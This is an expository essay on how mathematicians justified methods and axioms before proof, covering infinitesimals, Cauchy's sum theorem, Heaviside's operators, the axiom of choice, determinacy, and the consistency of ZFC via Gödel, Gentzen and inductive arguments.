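In 1797, Lazare Carnot returned to the idea of cancelling errors with a more general argument. He allowed that an infinitesimal calculation starts from slightly wrong equations, but argued that the error can be made as small as we like by shrinking the increments. If the increments have dropped out of the final equation, it relates two fixed quantities. Their difference is also fixed, so it can't shrink with the increments and must be zero. Kirsti Andersen, in *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus* (2011), argues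 that this is essentially different from Berkeley's idea. Carnot's argument doesn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand, but it does require that the error shrinks with the increments, which Carnot had no general way to prove.

### What the later foundations vindicated

In the nineteenth century Augustin-Louis Cauchy built calculus around limits, and Karl Weierstrass later expressed limits as inequalities. On this account, to say that x² has slope 2x is to say that for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that

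|((x + o)² − x²)/o − 2x| < ε whenever 0 < |o| < δ.

The expression on the left is just |o|, so δ can equal ε. Here too o is never zero. The slope is the number the ratio approaches, so nobody has to drop o at any step.

In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals could be made rigorous too, by constructing a larger number system that contains them and obeys the usual rules of algebra. Every finite number in it is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, which he called its *standard part*. If o is infinitesimal, the standard part of 2x + o is 2x, even when o is not zero.

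*Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) argues that Leibniz already had a coherent version of this idea, and that Berkeley mistook his relation of being infinitely close for strict equality. If so, Leibniz's procedure was more reasonable than Berkeley allowed. But Leibniz could not show, as Robinson later did, that infinitesimals could be added to the ordinary numbers without contradiction.

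Both foundations vindicated the rule for x² and most of what eighteenth-century mathematicians had calculated, but they replaced rather than vindicated the argument Berkeley attacked, which treats o first as something and then as nothing.

### A theorem that was false

Some habits that had served mathematicians well turned out to be wrong. One was to assume that what holds for finite sums also holds for infinite ones. If you add a few continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps, the sum has no jumps either. In his 1821 textbook, Cauchy claimed to prove that the same is true of any convergent series of continuous functions, meaning an infinite sum whose running totals approach a definite value.

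Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His example was

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous and the series converges for every x. Between −π and π its sum is x/2, so it climbs towards π/2, or about 1.57, as x approaches π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero, and just beyond π it starts again from about −1.57.

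The series converges more slowly as x approaches the jump at π. At x = 3.14 the full sum is 1.57, but the first ten terms add up to only about 0.016. No fixed number of terms gives a good approximation at all the points near π, and on the usual reading, Cauchy overlooked this in his proof.

Cauchy said nothing about the theorem for decades, then published a version with a stronger condition in 1853. Most historians think this condition was *uniform convergence*, which means that the same number of terms gives a good enough approximation at every point. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) argues that this modern definition is a poor guide to what he meant, because he was reasoning with infinitesimals. Robinson also thought the 1821 theorem was wrong as stated, but found that the 1853 version holds in his own system.

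The error probably arose partly because mathematicians had mostly worked with power series, such as 1 + x + x² + x³ + …, whose sums have no jumps inside the range where they converge. Abel's series was of a different kind, which Joseph Fourier had recently used to study heat. Engineers worry about a similar problem with learned methods, called distribution shift. The case also shows that a supposed proof can be wrong, since Cauchy thought he had proved his claim.

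### Heaviside's operators

Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English electrical engineer, did something similar in the 1890s. He solved equations about electric currents by treating the instruction "take the rate of change" as if it were a number.

Suppose someone closes a switch and a current y starts to build up in a coil. In suitable units it obeys y′ + y = 1, where y′ is its rate of change and y(0) = 0. Heaviside would write p for d/dt, the operation of taking the rate of change. The equation becomes (1 + p)y = 1, so

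y = 1/(1 + p) = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …,

with each term acting on the constant 1. Since p means differentiating, 1/p should mean the reverse, which is integrating from time 0. Integrating 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2 and three times gives t³/6. So

y = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − … = 1 − e^(−t).

Ordinary calculus confirms this. The rate of change of 1 − e^(−t) is e^(−t), the two add up to 1, and the current is zero at the start.

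But the same algebra also allows 1/(1 + p) = 1 − p + p² − …. The rate of change of a constant is zero, so this version gives y = 1, which satisfies the equation but has the current at full strength from the first instant. The user had to know which expansion to choose, and Heaviside worked out much of this by trying things and comparing the results.

Heaviside defended himself by saying that mathematics is an experimental science in which definitions come later, and asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he didn't fully understand digestion. The Royal Society, of which he was a Fellow, published the first two parts of his paper on operators in 1893. It rejected the third after a referee, the mathematician William Burnside, objected to its lack of rigour.

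Thomas Bromwich justified much of the method in 1916, and others later based it on the *Laplace transform*. This replaces a function y(t) with

Y(p) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−pt) y(t) dt.

The transform of y′ is pY − y(0), so differentiating y multiplies its transform by p only if y starts at zero, as it does here. The equation becomes (1 + p)Y = 1/p, so Y = 1/p − 1/(1 + p), which is the transform of 1 − e^(−t). The proof confirms the answer and shows when a user may treat p as a number.

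### What users could reasonably trust

Before any of these proofs, people could test calculus with arithmetic. When x increases from 3 to 3.001, x² increases from 9 to 9.006001, a rise of 6.001 per unit. This doesn't prove that the slope is exactly 6, but it would have shown that a rule giving 7 was wrong. Calculus also gave the same answers as Apollonius and Archimedes, who had found tangents and areas without it. Alexis Clairaut and his helpers used calculus to predict when Halley's comet would next pass closest to the Sun. It did so in 1759, about a month from the date they predicted. This was a less direct test of calculus because it also tested Newton's theory of gravity.

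A bad method would probably have failed these tests, so an astronomer in 1760 had good reason to rely on calculus for the kinds of curves and motions people had tested it on. He could be surer still of a particular result if he could check it by substitution or arithmetic. Berkeley was right that these successes didn't prove the method sound, but he underrated induction, which can provide strong evidence when the tests are good. The successes gave much less reason to believe that infinitesimals exist, since Weierstrass's limits give the same slopes without them. They also gave little support for conclusions about new kinds of series.

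Calculus and Heaviside's methods don't show that a method with good enough results will eventually be proved, since people tell these two stories because they ended well. If a hundred unproven methods had equally good early records, and sixty later received proofs while forty broke down and disappeared from the textbooks, a student who learned only from textbooks would hear only of the sixty that were vindicated. Nobody knows the real proportion, but some methods certainly failed. Around 1900 a school of Italian geometers had great success relying on intuition where they lacked full proofs, but by the 1930s some of its members were publishing theorems that turned out to be false.

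The calculus was also vindicated partly because later mathematicians chose what to keep. They looked for definitions that would preserve the results they trusted, and they repaired Cauchy's theorem by adding a condition. The calculus they proved sound was therefore a corrected version of the one Newton's followers had used.

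## The axiom of choice and the argument from an axiom's success

Later mathematicians proved the rules of calculus, but nobody can do the same for an axiom, because proofs start from axioms. Mathematicians traditionally defended an axiom as obvious. Early in the twentieth century they disagreed about whether the axiom of choice was obvious, and some began to defend it by pointing to what it let them prove.

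The *axiom of choice* is the assumption that, for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. A set is a collection of objects of any kind. Bertrand Russell illustrated the axiom with shoes and socks. Given infinitely many pairs of shoes, the rule "take the left shoe" picks one from every pair. There is no such rule for socks, because nothing distinguishes the two socks in a pair. With three pairs, you could pick three times, but with infinitely many you would never finish. The axiom implies that a set with one sock from each pair exists anyway.

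### Zermelo's proof and his defence of it

In 1883 Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, called it a "law of thought" that every set has a *well-ordering*, an arrangement in which every non-empty part of the set has a first member. The usual order of 0, 1, 2, … is a well-ordering. The usual order of the positive fractions isn't, because there is no smallest one, but they can be rearranged into a list that is well-ordered. Nobody could find a well-ordering of the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line.

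Ernst Zermelo proved in 1904 that there is one. His idea was roughly this:

1. Use the axiom of choice to pick one member from every non-empty part of the set, all at once.
2. Put the member picked from the whole set first.
3. Take it away, and put the member picked from the remainder second.
4. Carry on, past infinitely many steps if necessary, until nothing remains.

In *Believing the Axioms. I*, the philosopher Maddy (1988) describes the furor that followed. Zermelo's critics thought nobody should claim a set exists without defining it or giving a rule for constructing it, and step 1 does neither.

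Zermelo answered them in 1908 by pointing out that Cantor, Richard Dedekind and many others had used the axiom for years without stating it. He argued that only its self-evidence could explain this. Maddy notes that even René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue, among the axiom's severest critics, had used it in their own work without noticing. But unnoticed use shows only that an assumption comes naturally. Mathematicians had also found it natural to assume that every property determines a set, which leads to a contradiction.

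He also argued that mathematics needs the axiom, and listed seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it. One says that if you have an infinite list of sets, and the members of each set can be listed, then all their members together can be put in one list. You can prove this by writing out each set as a row, stacking the rows, and going through the grid diagonal by diagonal. But each set can be listed in many ways, and the proof requires choosing one listing for every set at once. Zermelo concluded that "principles must be judged from the point of view of science", rather than science from the point of view of principles.

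Algebra later provided a test of how much mathematicians needed the axiom. They use it to prove, for example, that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build all the others in exactly one way. Bartel van der Waerden included many such applications in his 1930 textbook *Modern Algebra*. His Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop the axiom from the second edition in 1937, but other algebraists protested so strongly at the resulting omissions that he restored the axiom in the third.

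### What else the axiom implies

The axiom of choice also has consequences that few people wanted. For example, we can sort the points of a circle with a circumference of 1 into families, where two points are in the same family if turning the circle by some fraction of a full turn, such as 1/2 or 3/7, moves one onto the other. The axiom lets us pick one point from each family to form a set M. We can then make a copy of M for every fraction from 0 up to but not including 1 by turning M through that fraction of a full turn. The copies don't overlap, they cover the whole circle, and there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers.

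Rotating a set doesn't change its length, so all the copies of M must have the same length. If that length were 0, the circle would have length 0, and if it were positive, the circle would be infinitely long. Both are false, so M has no length, not even zero. Mathematicians call such a set *non-measurable*.

In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces, then move and turn them to form two solid balls the same size as the first. This isn't a contradiction, because some of the pieces are so scattered that they have no defined volume, so the rearrangement doesn't have to preserve the total. Nobody could cut a real ball this way, but someone who judges an axiom by its consequences has to count this result as well as the theorems of algebra. The mathematician Jerry Bona joked that the axiom of choice is obviously true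 and the well-ordering principle obviously false, although the two are equivalent.

### Gödel's relative consistency proof

The axiom of choice had such odd consequences that it was reasonable to worry it might lead to a contradiction. In 1938 Kurt Gödel announced a proof that it couldn't, unless the other axioms of set theory already did.

Gödel described a restricted universe of sets, now called L, which grows in stages. Each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from those already present. Every set in L therefore has a kind of address, made up of the stage at which it first appears, a formula, and the earlier sets that the formula mentions. These addresses can be put in order, so the axiom of choice holds in L, because one can choose the member with the earliest address from each set. Gödel also proved that all the other axioms of set theory hold in L.

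Suppose someone derived a contradiction from the other axioms together with choice. They could rewrite the derivation so that every line was about only the sets in L. The other axioms prove that each axiom used in the derivation, including choice, holds in L, so the same contradiction would follow without assuming choice. This is a *relative consistency* proof, because it doesn't show that the other axioms are free of contradiction. It also doesn't show that choice is true, and in 1963 Paul Cohen proved that adding the denial of choice to the other axioms doesn't introduce a contradiction either.

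The proof also implies that mathematicians can't use arithmetic to decide whether to accept choice, whereas early users of calculus could use it to check a slope. L contains all the ordinary whole numbers, so any theorem about whole numbers alone that can be proved with choice can also be proved without it. If a computer found a counterexample to such a theorem, the other axioms would be at fault.

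### Judging axioms by their fruit

Russell proposed in 1907 that people believe the basic principles of mathematics largely because they can see that the consequences are true. Heron explains this *regressive method*, which Russell compared to the discovery of general laws in science, in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*. The method fits some cases well. People are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than they are of any axiom from which a logician might derive it, so a system that didn't imply it would be a bad one. But the method can also support an axiom that people later find they can do without. Russell used it to defend his axiom of reducibility, which most logicians eventually abandoned.

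Gödel developed the idea in 1947. He thought some axioms follow from the concept of a set, which later writers call *intrinsic* justification. He added that even an axiom without this support could earn acceptance through its success. Support from an axiom's consequences and usefulness is now called *extrinsic* justification. *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, 2020) reports that Gödel was especially interested in "verifiable" consequences, which mathematicians can also prove without the new axiom, but only by longer or less obvious arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) quotes his claim that a sufficiently fruitful axiom would deserve acceptance "at least in the same sense as any well-established physical theory".

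Maddy recorded how set theorists argue and found that they had used extrinsic arguments from the start. The philosopher George Boolos defended the axiom of replacement, one of the standard axioms, by saying that it had many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones. Maddy therefore denies that the standard axioms have a special status that new ones lack. *Believing the Axioms. II* (Maddy, 1988) lists ten kinds of extrinsic evidence, including new proofs of old theorems, answers to old questions, and unexpected connections between theories. Maddy thinks most of them resemble how scientists confirm hypotheses, but admits that nobody has explained why such evidence should lead to the truth, in mathematics or in science.

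### Whether physics confirms mathematics

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam looked for the evidence outside mathematics. Newton's law of gravitation relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the square of the distance between them, and it's hard to see how anyone could state it without numbers. Quine held that experiments test a theory as a whole, so experiments that support the law also support the mathematics in it. Putnam argued that it would be dishonest to rely on the law while denying that numbers exist. This is called the *indispensability argument*.

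One difficulty is that science may need very little mathematics. In the panel discussion *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), Solomon Feferman says that the mathematics scientists apply needs only systems that prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what the ordinary axioms of arithmetic prove. If so, successful physics gives hardly any support to the axioms needed for higher set theory.

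Maddy objected in the 1990s that scientists don't treat success as evidence for every part of a theory, although in 1988 she had thought that set theory owed much of its justification to its applications. Chemists used atoms successfully in the nineteenth century, but many of them doubted that atoms existed until Jean Perrin's experiments on particles suspended in liquid, around 1908. Physicists who study waves often assume that the sea is infinitely deep, and nobody takes their good predictions as evidence that it is. She also observed that set theorists don't wait for physicists to find out whether space is continuous before deciding which axioms to adopt.

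A defender of Quine could reply that physicists know how to put the real depth of the sea back into their equations, whereas nobody knows how to do physics without numbers. Hartry Field tried to do physics without them in 1980. Suppose a room contains only two cats and three dogs. You can add 2 and 3 to conclude that there are five animals. You could also reach this conclusion by logic alone, by saying that there is an animal, and another, and so on up to five, all different, and no more. Adding is quicker, but you learn nothing about the room that didn't already follow from the facts about the cats and dogs.

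Field claimed that all mathematics is like this. If a conclusion about the physical world follows from physical premises together with mathematics, it already follows from the physical premises alone. He called this property *conservativeness*. A conservative theory can be very useful without being true, because using it never leads from true physical premises to a false physical conclusion.

To apply this to physics, Field had to state physical laws without numbers. He did so for Newton's theory of gravity, using comparisons such as "this point lies between those two" and "these two points are as far apart as those two". Critics doubted whether the method would work for quantum mechanics. Stewart Shapiro also objected that if Field used only ordinary first-order logic, adding set theory would let people prove some new statements about points of space. These statements are artificial, but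 they are a problem for the general claim. If Field is right even about most of physics, engineers would have the same record of successful calculations whether or not numbers existed. That record would justify using mathematics but would not be evidence that mathematical objects exist.

### A game that never ends

The best test of Gödel's proposal comes from a family of axioms that nobody found obvious. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on a target, which is a set of infinite sequences of whole numbers. They then take turns naming whole numbers for ever, with Ann going first. Ann wins if the sequence they produce is in the target, and otherwise Ben wins. For example, if the target contains every sequence with the same number twice in a row, Ann can win by copying Ben's first number.

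A game is *determined* if one of the players has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. Every game with a fixed number of moves and no draws is determined, as one can show by working backwards from the last move. The game here has no last move, but David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that it is still determined if any win for Ann must become certain after finitely many moves. If Ann has no winning strategy, Ben can always reply so that she still has none, and she never reaches a position where her win is certain.

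Gale and Stewart also used the axiom of choice to construct a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. The construction well-orders all the possible strategies and goes through them in turn, making each one fail by putting a sequence into the target or leaving one out. *A Brief History of Determinacy* explains that this does not give a target that anyone can define. So although the axiom of choice implies that not every game is determined, set theorists could still assume that games with definable targets are.

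*Projective determinacy* is the axiom that every game with a *projective* target is determined. A projective set is one you can build by starting with simple regions of space, taking the shadows they cast on a plane, taking whatever lies outside the shadows, and repeating these steps as often as you like. The axiom implies that every projective set of real numbers has a well-defined length. Non-measurable sets like M still exist, but none of them is projective.

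Set theorists liked this consequence, and there were others. Each level of the projective sets has two classes, each consisting of the complements of the sets in the other. Mathematicians had found in the 1930s that a useful property called reduction holds for one class at the first level and the opposite class at the second. In a 1967 talk, John Addison discussed whether it would keep alternating. More of his colleagues expected the pattern to continue than to stop, and Gödel expected it to continue. About a month later, set theorists showed that it does if projective determinacy is true. Maddy reports that they came to regard this result as strong evidence for the axiom. The evidence is weaker than a successful prediction in physics, because the standard axioms can't settle the question at the third level, so mathematicians could compare the result only with what experts expected.

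Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin later found support of another kind. *Large cardinal axioms* assert that there are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Many set theorists find at least the weaker ones a natural extension of the idea that sets go on for ever. In 1984 Woodin derived projective determinacy from a large cardinal axiom even stronger than one that some experts suspected of being contradictory. Martin and Steel then derived it in *A proof of projective determinacy* (1989) from a far weaker axiom, which requires infinitely many of what are now called Woodin cardinals. Set theorists had introduced determinacy axioms and large cardinal axioms for different reasons, so the connection was a surprise, and many took it as evidence for both.

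### A prediction that came true

In 1970 Martin used a large cardinal axiom, the existence of a *measurable cardinal*, to prove that a certain class of games is determined. The class includes all games with *Borel* targets, which are sets built from simple sets by combining them repeatedly, without taking shadows. At the time nobody could prove the result for Borel games from the standard axioms. Five years later Martin published a proof that used only those axioms. Maddy counts this as a prediction, since mathematicians first got the result from the new axiom and later proved it without that axiom. The Borel result is also the clearest example of a "verifiable" consequence in Gödel's sense.

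Martin might instead have proved from the standard axioms that some Borel game isn't determined, which would have shown that measurable cardinals contradict those axioms. Passing this test made the axiom that measurable cardinals exist somewhat more credible.

But any axiom that is consistent with the standard ones would pass every test of this kind, because when both can answer a question, their answers have to agree. The axiom's denial would pass too, if it is also consistent with the standard axioms. Successes like Martin's are evidence that the axiom is consistent, and that it helps mathematicians find correct results before they can prove them by other means. They can't help anyone decide between two consistent axioms that disagree.

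Feferman makes a similar distinction. Harvey Friedman has looked for statements about finite objects that mathematicians can prove only by going beyond the standard axioms. Feferman replies that proving such a statement requires only a slightly strengthened form of the claim that large cardinal axioms are consistent. A person could accept this claim without believing that large cardinals exist.

### Rivals and the question of truth

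V = L is a rival axiom, according to which the sets in Gödel's restricted universe are all the sets there are. It implies that there are no measurable cardinals and that projective determinacy is false. It is also simple, it settles a great many open questions, and Gödel's proof shows that it is as safe as the standard axioms, so by some measures it is the more successful axiom.

In 1938 Gödel thought V = L would complete set theory in a natural way. By 1944 he had turned against it, because he thought axioms should allow as many sets as possible, and V = L allows as few as possible. Set theorists also complain that it leads to non-measurable sets that can be defined using very few projections. Those who favour determinacy call this a defect and say that V = L answers questions in the wrong direction, though Maddy grants that this is open to debate. Their complaint depends on already having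 an idea of the right direction. Two people who disagree about that can't settle the matter by comparing the axioms' consequences, since each will count different consequences as successes. Even someone who thinks sets are only a useful fiction may have to choose, because on one version of Field's view V = L and a slightly stronger form of projective determinacy can't both be conservative.

Feferman doubts that there is a right answer. He estimates that 99 per cent of mathematicians work in areas for which the standard axioms are more than enough. Gödel had hoped that new axioms would settle Cantor's *continuum hypothesis*, that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Feferman points out that no plausible large cardinal axiom has done so, and suspects that the question is too vague to have an answer. In *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?*,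 posted online before the panel discussion, Friedman (2000) added that apparently no well-known mathematician outside set theory was even considering new axioms. Maddy agreed that other fields didn't need them, but did not think this undermined set theorists' reasons for them. Her reply is persuasive if the aim is to do set theory well, but it doesn't show that the axioms are true.

Some philosophers deny that an axiom's success could ever show that it is true. William Tait compares the argument to one about geometry. Geometers often add "points at infinity", where parallel lines meet, to simplify many theorems, but nobody concludes that Euclid's plane contained these points all along. Mary Tiles thinks it circular to justify the foundations of mathematics by results that are supposed to rest on them. Her objection seems weaker where people know the results independently, as they know that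 2 + 2 = 4, but it's harder to answer when the results are about remote infinite sets.

Some philosophers reply that people should accept the axioms that best explain the rest of mathematics. Heron points out that there is no agreed account of what it would be for an axiom to explain a theorem, beyond implying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more modest approach, in which support comes from a whole network of statements that are each somewhat plausible and theorems that connect them, such as the derivation of determinacy from large cardinals. This is probably the best case for an axiom that isn't obvious, although it still depends on experts' judgements of what is plausible.

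Mathematicians can use an axiom without settling any of this. Zermelo recommended keeping track of which theorems need choice and which don't, and set theorists do the same for large cardinals. A typical theorem begins "if there is a measurable cardinal", and a reader who doubts that one exists can still accept the proof.

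## Set theory without a proof of consistency

Gödel showed that adding the axiom of choice can't introduce a contradiction unless the other axioms of set theory already contain one, but he didn't rule out that they do. A set of axioms is *consistent* if no one could ever derive a contradiction from it. Mathematicians have no proof that ZFC, the standard axioms including choice, is consistent, and because of another of Gödel's theorems, they are unlikely to find one that would satisfy a doubter.

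### Hilbert's programme

David Hilbert told a congress in Paris in 1900 that the most important thing to prove about any system of axioms was that they could never lead to contradictory results. The question became more urgent when mathematicians learned of Russell's paradox. Frege had assumed that every property determines a set. This implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, but such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

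Zermelo chose his 1908 axioms to block this argument. Glasman (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* that Zermelo still considered a consistency proof essential. Hilbert agreed that avoiding the known contradictions was not enough.

In the 1920s Hilbert divided mathematics into two parts. The *real* part contains calculations such as 7 + 5 = 12 and general statements that anyone can test by calculating, such as x + y = y + x. The *ideal* part contains everything that involves infinite collections. Hilbert regarded the ideal part as a tool for reaching real conclusions, and it could serve that purpose without being true, provided it never led to a false real conclusion.

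A consistency proof would guarantee that ZFC never proves a statement that a finite calculation could refute. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose ZFC proved the conjecture but some even number N was an exception. Someone could try every pair of smaller primes and confirm that none adds up to N. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, so it would prove both that N is the sum of two primes and that it isn't, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

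Hilbert wanted to prove consistency by finitary methods alone, because a proof that used infinite sets would not convince someone who doubted them. This seemed feasible because a proof is a finite string of symbols, so the claim that no proof ends in 0 = 1 is a claim about finite objects. By 1928 he thought a consistency proof for arithmetic was nearly complete. In September 1930 he declared in Königsberg, "We must know. We shall know," a day after Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city.

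### Gödel's second theorem

The first theorem is that any consistent system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a computer could list, leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. The second is that such a system can't prove its own consistency. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Give every formula and every proof a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, which can be written in the system's own language.
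2. Construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G".
3. Suppose the system proved G. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, so the system would also prove that a proof of G exists. This is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.
5. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, which therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
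6. If the system also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and by step 3 it would be inconsistent.

Hilbert's real methods are a small part of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent and can't prove it, real methods can't either.

A system's proof of its own consistency wouldn't have been reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement. Suppose a system proves both that 5 is prime and that 5 isn't prime. Since 5 is prime, either 5 is prime or 0 = 1. But 5 isn't prime, so 0 = 1. The same two steps prove any other statement, including that the system is consistent.

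Set theorists can prove that ZFC is consistent by adding a suitable large cardinal axiom. But any contradiction in ZFC would also be in the larger system, so the proof assumes more than it establishes. A doubter would then ask whether the larger system is consistent. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, points out that this regress is especially awkward for people who think only a proof can justify a mathematical belief.

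### What Gentzen proved about arithmetic

Chow explains in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that a consistency proof doesn't always require a stronger system, though people sometimes conclude from Gödel's theorem that it does. The theorem rules out a proof in the system itself or in any part of it, but a proof can use a system that is weaker in most respects and stronger in one. Gerhard Gentzen found such a proof in the 1930s for *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

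Chow explains the idea with a game. If the statement is that for every number there is a larger one, your opponent names a number, say 7, and you answer 8. That leaves 8 > 7, which anyone can check. In general, your opponent chooses when a statement begins "for every", you choose when it begins "there is", and you may go back and choose again. You win if you reach a true statement about particular numbers. Gentzen showed how to turn any proof from the axioms into a winning strategy for the statement it proves. Nobody can win with 0 = 1, because it is false and offers nothing to choose, so the axioms don't prove it.

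Gentzen also had to show that such a game always ends. Suppose you write down pairs of whole numbers, and each new pair must have a smaller first number, or the same first number and a smaller second one. After (2, 5) and (2, 4), you could jump to (1, 1,000,000). The list can be very long, but it must end, because the first number can fall only twice and the second can only decrease while the first stays the same. Gentzen needed the same principle for lists nested inside other lists to any depth. Everything else in his proof uses only *primitive recursive arithmetic*, a restricted system that most logicians identify with Hilbert's real methods.

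Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, said in a 2010 lecture that he didn't find Gentzen's proof convincing and suspected that Peano arithmetic was inconsistent. Chow replies that the argument for the principle Gentzen assumed is ordinary by mathematical standards, and that anyone who rejects it must also doubt many routine proofs. This seems right, though it won't persuade someone willing to doubt those proofs. Gentzen reduced the consistency of arithmetic to one further assumption that people can examine by itself, but nobody has done anything comparable for ZFC.

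### Evidence in place of proof

Set theory kept its place as the foundation of mathematics after Hilbert's programme failed. Glasman suggests this was partly a social victory, since Hilbert had already pushed his main opponents out of the leading German journal. But mathematicians could also have had good reasons to keep set theory, even if Hilbert wouldn't have accepted those reasons.

Hilbert was an *instrumentalist* about ideal mathematics: he valued it for its real conclusions, not as a description of anything. Paseau argues in *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence* that an instrumentalist doesn't need a proof of consistency. The aim is to be rationally confident that ideal methods never lead to false real conclusions, and a proof was only Hilbert's chosen means. Even a proof would not make people certain, because long proofs can contain mistakes. Perhaps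 a proof would justify a confidence of 0.99 and other evidence only 0.97, which is still high.

One objection is that mathematicians accept only proofs, so it is inconsistent to defend mathematics with anything other than a proof. Paseau compares this to counting the tricks in a game of whist to judge whether it was good company. The standards for doing mathematics, like the rules of a game, need not be the standards for deciding whether to do it.

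The instrumentalist still has to claim less than Hilbert did. Hilbert hoped that real methods could prove every real statement that ideal methods could, and Gödel's first theorem refutes that. A system's consistency also guarantees the truth of a theorem only when it is a statement like Goldbach's conjecture, which a single counterexample would refute. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it stays consistent when the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added. But the new system proves the false statement that a contradiction can be derived from ZFC.

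### The argument from survival

The simplest evidence that ZFC is consistent is that mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. In *truth and consistency*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Parsons (2003) says that experience has amply tested ZFC, since people were using its ways of reasoning before anyone wrote down the axioms.

The absence of the paradoxes Zermelo knew about is weak evidence that his axioms are consistent, because he designed them to avoid those paradoxes. Set theorists' continued attempts to derive contradictions from ZFC and from much stronger systems provide better evidence. Paseau reports that in 2006 Hugh Woodin promised that if anyone found a contradiction in ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, he would resign his chair and demand that it go to the first person to find one.

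Hartry Field denied that sets exist, so he couldn't say that the axioms of set theory are consistent because they are true. In *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, Paseau (2021) reports that Field instead said that if the axioms were inconsistent, someone would probably have found out by now.

Michael Dummett, in a passage quoted in Wiman's *Truth and Consistency* (2003), replied that this isn't yet an inductive argument. He grants that people found contradictions in some theories fairly quickly. But he says that to infer that a theory is consistent because it has lasted seventy-five years without a known contradiction, we would also need to know, by means other than induction, that some comparable theories that lasted that long are consistent.

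Wiman is unsure about this, because nobody can verify the laws of physics without induction either, yet people still think experiments support them. Dummett also seems to demand the wrong comparison. Suppose soldiers search a field for mines for a year and find none. If the field is clear, they were certain to find none, and nobody needs to study other clear fields to know that. To judge whether the field is clear, one needs to know how often the soldiers would miss a mine that was there.

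A consistent theory will always survive a search for contradictions. Suppose someone starts out thinking that ZFC is equally likely to be consistent or inconsistent. If an inconsistent theory had a 10 per cent chance of surviving a century of searching, ZFC's survival raises the odds that it is consistent to 10 to 1. If the chance was 90 per cent, the odds rise only to about 1.1 to 1. Examples of theories known to be consistent would not help estimate that chance. They could help set the starting odds, because a theory of a kind that is usually consistent deserves more confidence from the beginning. Dummett was right that Field needed to know more, but most of what he needed to know was about inconsistent theories.

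### Systems that failed

Logicians have proposed several systems that turned out to be inconsistent:

| System | Proposed | Contradiction found |
|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1901, by Bertrand Russell, who told Frege in 1902 |
| Alonzo Church's system of logic | 1932 | 1935, by Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1942, by Rosser |
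| Per Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | about 1972, by Jean-Yves Girard |
| William Reinhardt's cardinals, added to ZFC | late 1960s | 1971, by Kenneth Kunen |

Frege's system lasted eight years before a contradiction was found, and the others lasted less. Parsons also notes how quickly such contradictions came to light. These cases suggest that when a new system contains a contradiction people are able to find, specialists have tended to find it within a few years. ZFC has lasted many times longer, so it probably doesn't contain a contradiction that people are able to find.

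But the list can't show how often an inconsistent system survives for a century, because it leaves out every system whose contradiction nobody has found. This is true however quickly people found the contradictions in the systems it includes.

Reinhardt's cardinals are the most worrying case because the contradiction was harder to derive than Frege's, which takes a couple of lines. Reinhardt proposed that one can map the whole universe of sets into itself, moving some of the sets, so that whatever is true of any sets is also true of the sets they are mapped to. This looked like a natural extension of other large cardinal axioms, and Kunen needed a clever argument to show that it contradicts ZFC. Paseau concludes that Kunen's result makes it hard to say that any contradiction in ZFC would be short and that people would therefore have found it by now.

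### Proofs that nobody has found

Deriving a contradiction from ZFC would mean finding a proof, and people often fail to find proofs that exist. Koskensilta (2013), in *extramathematical notions and the CH*, made this objection using the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have looked for a proof since the nineteenth century without success, but few conclude that ZFC can't prove it.

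*The price of mathematical scepticism* (Levy, 2022) cites a similar example from Joel David Hamkins. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose that in 1700 someone had added its negation to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. The resulting theory would have been inconsistent if those axioms imply the theorem, as most logicians now expect. Yet many clever people would have failed to find the contradiction for nearly three hundred years, until Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s.

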